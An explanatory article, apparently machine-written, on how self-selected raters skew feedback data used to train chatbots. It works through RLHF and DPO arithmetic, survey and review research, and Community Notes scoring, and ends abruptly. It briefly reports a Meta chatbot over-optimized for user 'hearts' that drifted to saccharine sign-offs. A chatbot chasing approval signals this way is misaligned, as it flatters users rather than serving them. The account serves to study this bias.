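# How a self-selected user base skews crowdsourced feedback and preference data

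## How feedback from volunteers enters a model, and where the skew comes in

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Developers then adjust them using people's judgments, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, a vote between two answers, or a sample reply written by hand. Some of these people are paid, but many others are volunteers who choose to rate an answer while using a chatbot or social network. Statisticians call this self-selection, and it means that people who take part may differ systematically from those who do not. Requests for such feedback are now routine. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 32 products that ask users to judge their AI features, including ChatGPT, Google Search, WhatsApp and Reddit.

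If most of the people giving feedback share an outlook, the model can come to share it too, as an example with two groups of people can show. The size of the effect depends on how far the rater pool (the people whose ratings count, weighted by how often each one rates) differs from the target population (the people whose views the feedback should represent). It also depends on how hard training pushes the model toward what the raters liked.

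### Who joins, who rates, and how often

Three filters separate a population from a pool of raters. Only some people join a platform, only some of those users give feedback, and some of those raters give far more of it than others.

Suppose a chatbot can give two answers, X and Y, to a question about a disputed tax. Its developer wants it to suit a country of 100 million adults, half in group A and half in group B. Group A prefers X 80 percent of the time and group B 30 percent, so support for X in the country is 55 percent. The chatbot runs on a platform with 10 million users, 60 percent of them from group A. If every user rated the answers, support for X would be 60 percent. But only 12 percent of the group A users and 2 percent of the group B users rate answers, so there are 720,000 raters from A and 80,000 from B. Because 90 percent of the raters come from group A, measured support for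 X is 75 percent.

The platform's membership accounts for 5 of the 20 points of error, and the decision to rate accounts for the other 15. Anyone who checked only the platform's demographics would find a mild imbalance and miss most of the error.

X, formerly Twitter, has a gap of this kind between its members and its active members. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared the two using the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. In 2024, X's users still leaned slightly Democratic by presidential vote, but when Törnberg weighted them by how often they posted about politics, there was a modest Republican majority. In 2020, the same weighting gave Democrats a lead of roughly 45 percentage points. A platform's membership is therefore a poor guide to the political lean of its posts, which can reverse within four years.

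The second filter can let very few messages through. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to add a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of the model's messages get one. The hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm way to end a conversation. The feedback therefore depends on when people give it as well as on who gives it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta on tuning chatbots in live use, describes users who skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and press it for the final, concrete answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about unintentional signals. People copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from an open-ended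 chat, however much they enjoyed it. A model trained on these signals can learn to favor farewells even if every group of users clicks equally often.

On the third filter, Kim and Noh's *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) covers 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. The most active tenth of commenters wrote about half of all comments, while the least active half wrote 15 percent. Commenting was most unequal on political news. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few accounts had far more interactions than the rest on X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab, and that this concentration was fairly stable over time. The evidence is strongest for likes and replies received. Posts were sometimes spread more evenly across people within the study's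 five-day windows.

Unequal activity skews an average only if the more active people think differently from the less active ones. In politics they often do. Törnberg found that people with the widest gap between their feelings about the two parties post about politics most. In the example, if each A rater votes three times as often as each B rater, group A supplies 96 percent of the votes instead of 90, and measured support for X rises from 75 to 78 percent. The increase is small only because the second filter has already removed most of group B.

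Whether all of this counts as error depends on the target population. If a company wants only to please its own users, 60 percent is the right figure and the first filter introduces no error. Han and colleagues defend user feedback on roughly these grounds. They argue that expert annotators (people, paid or volunteer, who rate, rank or write model answers for training) follow researchers' guidelines, so their judgments may not match what everyday users want. That is a fair point against annotators, but the 75 percent figure is still 15 points above what the platform's own users prefer.

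### Ratings, solicited examples and ordinary posts

Volunteer feedback enters a model most directly through ratings of answers. Many of these ratings are preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person preferred. Volunteers also supply solicited examples, which are statements or answers that a developer asks users to submit as training material. For example, xAI asked users of X for material to train its chatbot Grok. People who never meant to give feedback also contribute, because developers train models on ordinary posts.

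For solicited examples, the second filter excludes many people because writing an answer takes more effort than clicking on one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAssistant Conversations, a project for which over 13,000 volunteers contributed training material in 35 languages. Of these contributors, 89.1 percent identified as male, and the median age was 26. For ordinary posts, the second filter is the choice to write rather than just read, and Ziems and colleagues note that an active minority of users produces most of the content on the web.

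The type of feedback also affects how training treats a majority view. Developers usually use solicited examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The model learns to produce the sample answers when given the matching prompts, and no separate model scores its attempts (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). This training pulls the model toward the frequencies in its data. If 75 percent of the submitted examples favour X, a model that fits them perfectly will give X 75 percent of the time. Training on posts has the same effect, except that a developer normally mixes one platform's posts with a great deal of other text, which dilutes them. Ratings go through a further step, which can make the model favour the majority's choice much more often than the raters did.

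### From votes to a reward, and from a reward to a model

The first job is to turn votes into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that many alignment datasets take for granted, according to Ziems and colleagues. It gives every answer a number, the reward, and assumes that

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(reward of X) / (exp(reward of X) + exp(reward of Y))

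Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If they are equal, raters split evenly. If 75 percent of raters prefer X, the gap must be ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. In a pool that matched the country, 55 percent would prefer X, and the gap would be ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The 20-point error in measured support has made the reward gap more than five times as large as it should be.

Nobody can collect votes on every answer a chatbot might give, so developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to score answers as the raters would. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. For each vote, training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen answer scores above the rejected one, by whatever margin makes the full set of votes most probable. In the standard form, a vote consists of a prompt, a winner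 and a loser, with no field for who cast it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would wreck the chatbot, which would drift toward odd text that happens to score well. So the quantity that training maximizes is the average reward minus a penalty, and the penalty is a number called beta times a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known solution to this problem:

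new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / beta)

A smaller beta means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. With only two answers, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by exp(reward gap / beta). If beta is 0.5 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, the skewed pool's gap of 1.10 turns even odds into 9 to 1, so the chatbot gives X 90 percent of the time. The representative pool's gap of 0.20 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

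| Whose votes count | Share of votes from A | Support for X | Reward gap | Chatbot gives X (beta = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 60% |
| Every user of the platform | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| The actual raters | 90% | 75% | 1.10 | 90% |
| The same raters, A voting three times as often | 96% | 78% | 1.28 | 93% |

The last column reflects both the skew and the way optimization exaggerates any majority, even one measured accurately. The representative pool, with 55 percent for X, yields a chatbot that gives X 60 percent of the time. At beta = 1 the chatbot reproduces the raters' split, giving X 75 percent of the time with the skewed pool and 55 percent with the representative one. At beta = 0.25 those figures rise to 99 and 69 percent. (These values of beta only illustrate the formula.) Skew does the most harm when it reverses the majority. If group B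 preferred X only 10 percent of the time, the country would favour Y by 55 to 45, but the actual raters would still choose X 73 percent of the time, and at beta = 0.5 the chatbot would give the less popular answer 88 percent of the time.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to show that the reward gap between two answers equals beta times the change in their log odds. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves only the votes and the chatbot's own probabilities, so the chatbot can train on the votes directly. This saves a good deal of computation, but it doesn't reduce the skew because DPO has the same optimum. In the example, the loss is lowest when beta times the change in log odds equals ln 3, which again means 90 percent.

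The example assumes that each answer has one reward for everyone, so it treats a split between groups as indecision within each person. If 75 percent of raters always pick X and the rest never do, the votes look the same as if every rater picked X three times in four. If prompts contained clues about who was asking, a reward model could learn that different people want different answers, and the skew would shrink. The main example also assumes that all raters cast the same number of votes, that training reaches the optimum, and that the volunteers' votes are the only reward.

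Meta's experiment with hearts shows how the last assumption can fail. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with two others based on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. Those two had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart model had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the 0.1 version drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the version without, and the 0.3 version drew 28 percent more. The 0.3 version's tone became noticeably more cheerful, and optimizing too hard for hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts came from one message in a thousand and were combined with two other rewards, yet they changed how the chatbot talked to everyone in that arm of the test. This was a change in tone, and it doesn't show whether the people who send hearts also differ in their opinions.

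### Why more ratings do not help

Türkoğlu notes that about 40 people, mostly English speakers, supplied the human judgments for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Against that, 800,000 volunteers sound like a great improvement, and Frik and colleagues do describe user feedback as potentially more representative than the work of trained annotators. But size alone cannot make it so. The reason is an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

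sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of opinion in the population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between responding and opinion across the whole population, including people who didn't respond.

To derive the identity, we mark each person 1 if they responded and 0 if they didn't. The sample average is then the average of mark times opinion, divided by the average mark, which is f. Subtracting the population average leaves the covariance of mark and opinion, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. The derivation doesn't assume random sampling or any other probability model, so the identity is exact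 for any dataset in which people report their opinions truthfully.

In the example, f is 0.008, since 800,000 people out of 100 million rate. The middle term is 11.1 and σ is 0.50, so the error of 20 points corresponds to a correlation of just 0.036, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. If the platform ran a campaign that doubled participation in both groups, the middle term would fall to 7.8, but the correlation would rise to 0.051. The error would stay at exactly 20 points because nine raters in ten would still come from A. Yet the 75 percent figure would look more precise, because its standard margin of error, already about a tenth of a point, would shrink. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

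A simple random sample of six people from the country would have about the same expected squared error as the 800,000 volunteers. This doesn't vindicate the forty contractors, who aren't a random sample either. Meng gets similar ratios from real data. For the 2016 American presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

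The correlation ρ can differ from question to question, so the same pool can be sound on one and useless on another. Where groups A and B agree, say on whether a reply answered the user's question, ρ is close to zero and it makes no difference that A supplies nine votes in ten. The identity concerns averages. It applies directly to the two-answer example, where the reward gap depends only on an average, but it does not describe how a real reward model generalizes from the prompts in its training data to new ones.

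COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check very large surveys against an official count. In the first half of 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey, which recruited people through Facebook's news feed, collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults on whether they had been vaccinated. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared both surveys with the first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May, the Facebook estimate was 17 percentage points too high (70 percent, against an official 53 percent, according to a 2021 Harvard news article), and the Census estimate was 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses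 gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of 10 people would be expected to give.

A panel from Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses per wave did far better. The official figure fell within the panel's margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos recruits its members by post from a random sample of addresses and gives tablets to those without internet at home.

The share of adults without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low in the Facebook survey, but education doesn't seem to fully explain the big surveys' errors. The Census survey was still far off after reweighting by education and race. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship may be one of the missing factors that connect answering a survey with getting vaccinated.

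The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey about a tenth of that size was off by 14. The errors of separate surveys don't reliably cancel out either. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found that 29 were significantly wrong about the vaccination rate, and 24 of those overestimated it.

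The vaccine researchers could compute the correlation because they knew the true answer. A developer with a file of votes usually has no such benchmark. Everyone in the file responded, so it can't directly show how responding relates to opinion. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in preference data, which developers often gather selectively and in which the missing judgments may not be missing at random. One example is compar:IA, a French government site where volunteers vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. By February 2026 it had drawn more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) say that the site's users skew toward people already interested in AI or digital tools. To protect privacy and keep the site easy to use, its operators don't record age, education or profession,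 so they can't measure the skew or reweight the votes to correct it.

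## Product and seller ratings: what two decades of research on online reviews found

Online shops and marketplaces have relied on volunteered ratings since the 1990s. Researchers studying these ratings have sometimes had a record of what people who didn't leave one thought, which compar:IA's operators lack. In a few cases, they have also changed who gives a rating and observed how the scores changed. That makes reviews the best-measured kind of voluntary feedback, although they mostly measure satisfaction with a purchase.

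### The J-shaped distribution

In Amazon data from 2005, 78 percent of book ratings and 73 percent of DVD ratings were four or five stars. A plot of all the ratings looks like the letter J, with some at one star, hardly any in the middle and many more at five. Even products that averaged about three stars had few three-star ratings.

Two kinds of self-selection could explain why product ratings have a high average, with some one-star ratings and few in the middle. Acquisition bias raises the average because people buy what they expect to like, so those who would have disliked a product rarely review it. It doesn't explain the one-star ratings. Under-reporting bias reduces the number of middling ratings because buyers who had a very good or very bad experience are more inclined to write reviews than those who found the product all right.

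In a controlled experiment, researchers had everyone in a group review the same music CD. The CD's Amazon ratings had a J-shaped distribution, but the group's ratings had a single peak and a significantly lower average, with only 3 percent of people giving five stars. Because the experiment removed both biases at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

Acquisition bias isn't always an error. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, point out that someone thinking of buying a product may only want to hear from people who were interested enough to buy it. Under-reporting is still a problem for that shopper, because it makes the reviews unrepresentative even of buyers.

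The J-shaped distribution is also less universal than early work on Amazon suggested. Schoenmueller and colleagues collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and measured polarity, the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale. If people used all five stars equally, polarity would be 40 percent. More than two-thirds of the platforms were above that, including Amazon and Airbnb, but Netflix, the film site MovieLens and the beer site RateBeer averaged below 30 percent. The number of reviews per reviewer accounted for 39 percent of the variation in polarity between platforms. Someone who writes one review a year is probably describing an unusually good or bad experience, unlike someone who rates every film they see.

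Platforms differ in many other ways, so Schoenmueller and colleagues also compared frequent and infrequent reviewers of the same restaurants on Yelp. Across 36,882 restaurants, infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for frequent reviewers. The researchers also ran an experiment with 307 students. Some had to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read, while others reviewed the one they would be most likely to write about. The self-chosen reviews clustered at the extremes, while the assigned ones peaked at four stars. Acquisition bias can't explain that difference, because both groups were reviewing things they had already chosen to consume.

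Selective reviewing also makes the average less useful. For 39 popular songs, the average Amazon rating explained 0.4 percent of the variation in sales rank on Amazon. Ratings from 146 paid survey-takers, who had to rate every song they knew from a list, explained 17 percent. (Thirty-nine songs is a small sample, and the survey-takers weren't representative of music buyers either.)

These results complicate the worry that a few people supply most of the ratings. Heavy raters may hold unusual opinions, but they are less choosy about what they rate and may be more willing to disagree. *Frequent or infrequent*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes research in which frequent reviewers posted opinions that contradicted the majority, while infrequent ones often stayed silent to avoid disapproval. Giving heavy raters less weight to correct for their numerous ratings could therefore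 make the overall feedback more extreme and more conformist.

### Early buyers

The mix of reviewers also changes over a product's life. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, modeled buyers who can judge some things before paying, such as a book's author, and other things only afterward, such as its contents. Fans of the author buy first. If fans also tend to enjoy the contents more, the first reviews overstate what the average reader would think:

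bias = ρ × k × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between liking the author beforehand and liking the contents afterward, σ is the spread of opinion about the contents, and k is how many standard deviations keener the early buyers are than the average person. The formula has the same form as Meng's identity. If the keenest 40 percent of people buy first, and keenness is spread evenly over its range, k is 1.04. With a correlation of 0.3 and a spread of 0.8 stars, even honest reviewers would produce early ratings that are a quarter of a star too high.

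Li and Hitt tested the idea on 2,203 hardback books and about 135,000 Amazon reviews. The running average rating fell over time for 71 percent of the books and rose for 18 percent. In their fitted curve for the whole sample, ratings start 0.42 stars above a long-run level of 3.89, and the gap halves about every four and a half weeks. Leaving out the first five reviews of each book, which the author's friends might have written, made almost no difference. Ratings were more likely to decline for books by more prolific authors, who presumably have more fans. The percentages are probably somewhat too high. Each data point is an average of all reviews so far, so neighboring points share most of their reviews, and ordinary significance tests then detect trends too often.

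For 427 books, the average rating fell below its eventual level before recovering. The dip came between the sixth and nineteenth weeks and averaged about 0.16 stars. Li and Hitt take the dip as evidence that buyers had trusted the fans' ratings, bought books that didn't suit them and left disappointed reviews. If buyers had allowed for the fans' enthusiasm, the ratings would still have declined, but not below their eventual level.

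### Silence on eBay

Buyers on eBay in the early 2000s had a reason to keep quiet about a disappointing sale, because the seller might retaliate with a bad rating. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, used this two-way rating system to estimate what silent buyers had experienced. Their data covered 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left a rating in 68 percent of them, and 99 percent of those ratings were positive.

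Both sides stayed silent in 11.8 percent of auctions, compared with the roughly 7 percent expected if their decisions to stay silent had been unrelated. Sales that disappointed both parties could explain the excess, but so could people's tendency to return praise. To separate these explanations, Dellarocas and Wood built a model with three sets of unknowns: how often sales turn out good, mediocre or bad for each side, how likely a trader is to report each outcome, and how much one side's rating speeds up or slows down the other's. They found the values that best fit the data on who rated, in what order and on which day.

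The table below gives the estimates for buyers. The reporting rates are for buyers whose seller hasn't yet left a rating, and the last column is the product of the other two.

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of reporting it | Reports per 1,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 78.9% | 67.7% | 534 |
| Mediocre | 20.4% | 2.6% | 5 |
| Bad | 0.7% | 78.6% | 6 |

About a fifth of buyers were mildly dissatisfied, yet 98 percent of the reports in the table are good. Very dissatisfied buyers did report, although the estimate of how many did so is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 97 percent. Fear of retaliation seems to have deterred some of them. They became about 2.5 times as likely to report at any given moment once the seller had posted a positive rating and could no longer retaliate with a complaint. These findings come only from coin auctions and depend on a model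 that assumes traders don't misreport what happened.

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) used eBay's internal records to divide each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that drew no rating. A seller with 90 positive ratings from 100 sales scores 90 percent, and one with 90 from 200 sales scores 45 percent, though both could display a perfect public record. The average seller was over 99 percent positive on the public measure and about 64 percent on the new one. In an experiment, eBay ranked high-scoring sellers higher in the search results of randomly chosen buyers. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again, which suggests that missing ratings contain information about sellers.

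### Asking people who would not have written

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions and Increase Their Representativeness* (Karaman, 2021) uses 389,789 surveys that a hotel group collected from members of its loyalty program. The surveys include private ratings from guests who never posted a review, which the eBay researchers had to estimate in their own data. At the end of the survey, the hotel group asked a random quarter of respondents to post a public review as well.

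Hardly any guests posted a review without being asked. Karaman's fitted model implies that, without a request, 0.2 percent of guests who privately rated their stay 7 out of 10 posted a review, compared with 1.5 percent of those who rated it 1. When the hotel asked, the figures rose to 37 and 59 percent, which cut the ratio between the two groups from more than six to 1.6. Karaman also compared reviewers' private ratings with those of all surveyed guests using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.078 without requests and 0.016 with them.

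The requests brought in more mid-range ratings, but the average public rating stayed just as inflated because the happiest guests were still the most likely to accept the invitation. Everyone in the comparison had also already answered a survey that about 98 percent of invited guests ignored. The requests therefore made reviewers more like survey-takers, who may differ from the hotels' other customers. Choi et al. estimate that messages asking buyers for a review had almost no effect on products with no reviews yet, which they attribute to a reluctance to go first.

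*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023) describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews. The coupon led more guests to write reviews, and the reviews it brought in were more negative on average than those written without an incentive. A coupon may reach a different group than a polite request does because it gives guests with nothing nice to say a reason to write that is unrelated to their stay. In an earlier experiment, Airbnb hid the reviews that guests and hosts wrote about each other until both had written one or the deadline had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that this increased reviewing, reduced retaliation and lowered ratings slightly.

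### One early vote

Seeing how others voted can also skew ratings, even when the voters are representative. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe a five-month experiment on a social news site. They gave some of 101,281 new comments a false upvote or downvote, assigned at random, as soon as the comments appeared. A false upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

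Selection affects who posts a rating, while social influence changes the rating a person posts. A developer could in principle correct for selection by reweighting the raters, but reweighting cannot recover the ratings people would have given had they not seen the existing score. The two effects can also offset each other. In the hotel data, guests who posted without a request saw the existing average as they wrote, and many moved their rating toward it. Among guests who privately gave 2 out of 10, only 60 percent of those who posted without a request gave the matching one star, compared with 96 percent of those who wrote by request and saw no average. Karaman found that this conformity made the unrequested ratings more representative because it made them less extreme. The balance varies by site. *The platform matters*, a study of hotel reviews, found that TripAdvisor users were less selective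 about posting, but that guests with negative survey answers posted more positive ratings there.

### Can readers correct for the selection?

A reader who knows how reviews are biased can correct for the bias. Suppose a good product pleases 80 percent of its buyers and a poor one 50 percent, and that half of the pleased buyers write reviews but only 5 percent of the rest do. The good product's reviews will be 98 percent positive and the poor one's 91 percent. A naive reader would buy the poor product because 91 percent looks high. Knowing the reporting rates lets a reader recognize that 91 percent indicates a poor product and, with enough reviews, almost always tell the two apart.

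*Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a stream of customers who each see earlier reviews, decide whether to buy in light of their own tastes, and may then add a review. Because the reviews affect who buys next, the selection keeps changing. Customers can still learn the product's true quality if they interpret reviews by Bayes' rule, considering how probable the observed reviews would be at each level of quality given who would have bought and written. To do this, they need to know how selection works, and different levels of quality have to produce different patterns in the information the site displays. In the example above, if displeased buyers never wrote reviews, both products would have perfect scores. Only the share of buyers who left no review would then distinguish the products, and most shops don't publish it.

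Learning can be quick when these conditions hold. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model of biased ratings to eBay's records and found that after 25 transactions, buyers would identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Real shoppers seem to do worse than ideal ones. The dip in ratings that Li and Hitt found suggests this, and Yuan, Hong and Pavlou (2012), in *Do Consumers Trust Online Product Reviews?*, concluded from a randomized experiment that consumers can't fully correct for acquisition and under-reporting bias.

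### When the reader is a training algorithm

A standard reward model is an extreme case of the naive reader, because it has no information about who declined to vote. The skewed votes on the disputed tax are indistinguishable from votes by a representative pool in a country where three-quarters of people prefer X, so the model learns the same thing from both.

The developer is better placed than the algorithm and, in one respect, than a shopper. Chat logs show which answers drew no reaction, so a developer could compute something like Nosko and Tadelis's score. But only about a third of eBay buyers left no feedback, whereas hardly any of Meta AI's messages get a heart, so a developer can learn little about any one answer from the lack of a heart.

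Several of the findings on reviews should carry over to preference data. People with moderate reactions are likely to be missing from thumbs-up data too, and a product's first users are likely to be enthusiasts. Asking more people to rate may correct the shape of the distribution without correcting its average. Other findings carry over less well. Inflated stars matter less when a rater chooses between two answers, because generosity toward both cancels out. Social influence requires raters to see other people's scores, so it should affect public upvotes much more than private votes on a chatbot's answers.

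The theory of learning from reviews fits contested questions least well, because it assumes a true quality for readers to discover. A fan and a skeptic may enjoy a book to different degrees, but both reviews carry information about how good it is. Votes on a disputed tax may reflect only the preferences of different groups, with no common quality behind them. For the same reason, nobody can convert Li and Hitt's 0.42 stars into an estimate of political skew. Satisfaction isn't entirely separate from ideology, though. USApp's *Does the partisan divide extend to online reviews?* (2021) reports that customers' ideology affects both how much they like a product and how they write a review.

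Inflated early ratings are also partly self-correcting, because they attract buyers from outside the fan base, whose disappointed reviews lower the average. A chatbot trained to please its current raters may instead narrow its rater pool, since people who dislike it can leave and stop voting.

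## Community Notes on X: an algorithm built to offset a one-sided crowd

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking program on X, takes account of who cast each vote, which a standard reward model does not. It compares each volunteer's votes with everyone else's and uses the pattern to discount support that comes from only one side. X publishes the program's code and data, so outside researchers have tested how well this works. X also uses the votes to train an AI model that writes notes.

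### From a proposed note to a public one

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that people need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the platform's rules to join. New members can only rate notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't, and they can write notes once their score reaches five.

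A contributor who considers a post misleading can propose a note, which is a short text that usually links to a source. At first, only other contributors can see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm labels it Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. X shows Helpful notes to everyone under the post. The label can change as ratings come in, until X locks it after two weeks.

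Most notes never reach Helpful status. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) put the effective minimum for that status at ten ratings. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that, as of March 2025, 12 percent of the notes that called a post misleading were Helpful, 3 percent were Not Helpful and 85 percent were still undecided.

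During the pilot, Twitter displayed the notes that the most contributors rated helpful. Contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject the rest, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite network studies in which contributors split into polarized clusters. Twitter therefore switched to a bridging algorithm, which ranks content higher when people who usually disagree rate it well.

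### The scoring model

The algorithm converts ratings to numbers (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and assumes that the rating rater u gives note n is roughly

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of ratings to be favorable, and i_u is the leniency of the rater. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n, are positions on a single scale that runs from negative to positive. Their product is positive when viewpoint and slant match, and negative when they clash. What remains is i_n, the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains, and this is the note's helpfulness score. In the basic version of the rule, which Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, X publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. (The production system adds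 further models and filters.)

The algorithm has no data on the raters' politics. It fits μ, i and f to the ratings, so the viewpoint scale captures whatever division best explains who agrees with whom. In the United States, that division is between left and right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the sign of f_n matched the party of the post's author for about 95 percent of notes on posts by members of Congress.

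The search minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors plus two penalties: 0.15 times the sum of the squares of μ and all the i values, and 0.03 times the sum of the squares of all the f values. Because the penalty weight on i is five times that on f, the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remaining approval raises the note's i value.

Suppose the raters form two blocs, A at f_u = +1 and B at f_u = −1, with μ at 0.2 and everyone's leniency at zero. If 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B find a note helpful, then 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1. Solving gives f_n = 0.4 and i_n = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A note that 90 percent of each bloc finds helpful has no slant (f_n = 0) and an i_n of 0.7, so X publishes it.

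When the blocs are the same size, a simple average also separates these notes, giving the slanted one 50 percent and the one both blocs like 90 percent. If A outnumbers B nine to one, the slanted note's average rises to 82 percent, nearly level with the other note's. But its bridging score is still 0.3, because the two equations describe a typical member of each bloc regardless of the bloc's size, so bridging can fully correct for this part of the skew.

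The example took the blocs' positions as given, but the algorithm has to infer them, and the ratings don't determine where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. Suppose we move both blocs down by 0.8, to +0.2 and −1.8, which puts the average rater of the nine-to-one crowd at zero. If we also raise the score of the note slanted toward A to 0.62 and lower that of its mirror image to −0.02, the model predicts exactly the same ratings as before.

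| Note | Helpful to A / to B | Average, equal blocs | Average, nine to one | Score, blocs at +1 and −1 | Score, blocs at +0.2 and −1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by both | 90% / 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Slanted toward A | 90% / 10% | 50% | 82% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Slanted toward B | 10% / 90% | 50% | 18% | 0.30 | −0.02 |

When the blocs are at +1 and −1, each bloc's approval counts for half of a note's score. In the last column, A's approval counts for 90 percent, so bridging again amounts to counting raters, and X would publish a one-sided note.

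Both sets of positions fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties decide between them. The penalty on viewpoints is smallest when the average rater sits at zero, which favors the positions that follow the headcount. The penalty on note scores favors the balanced positions, provided that notes slanted each way are about equally common. Suppose there are as many raters as notes, half of the notes divide the blocs, and every rater rates every note. Under the published weights, A's approval then counts for about 70 percent of a note's score, so bridging would have corrected half of the imbalance.

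Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditing the Auditors* that the model recovers each note's true helpfulness if raters are honest and numerous. Their proof assumes that the average rater's position on the scale is already known, but the ratings of a lopsided crowd do not determine that position.

When one bloc is a small minority, many notes also get no ratings from it. If one rater in ten belongs to B, about 35 percent of notes with ten ratings will have none from B, compared with 0.1 percent in a balanced crowd. With the blocs at +1 and −1, if only members of A rate a note and 90 percent of them rate it favorably, it would get a slant of about 0.58 and a score of about 0.12. The algorithm would withhold it even if B would have liked it. Bridging also can't help when both blocs share a mistaken belief, or when the people who would have objected never joined.

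### Who rates

Alimohammadi and colleagues estimate that the larger of the two camps made up 58 percent of actual raters in mid-2022 and 63 percent after October 2022, which is much closer to an even split than nine to one.

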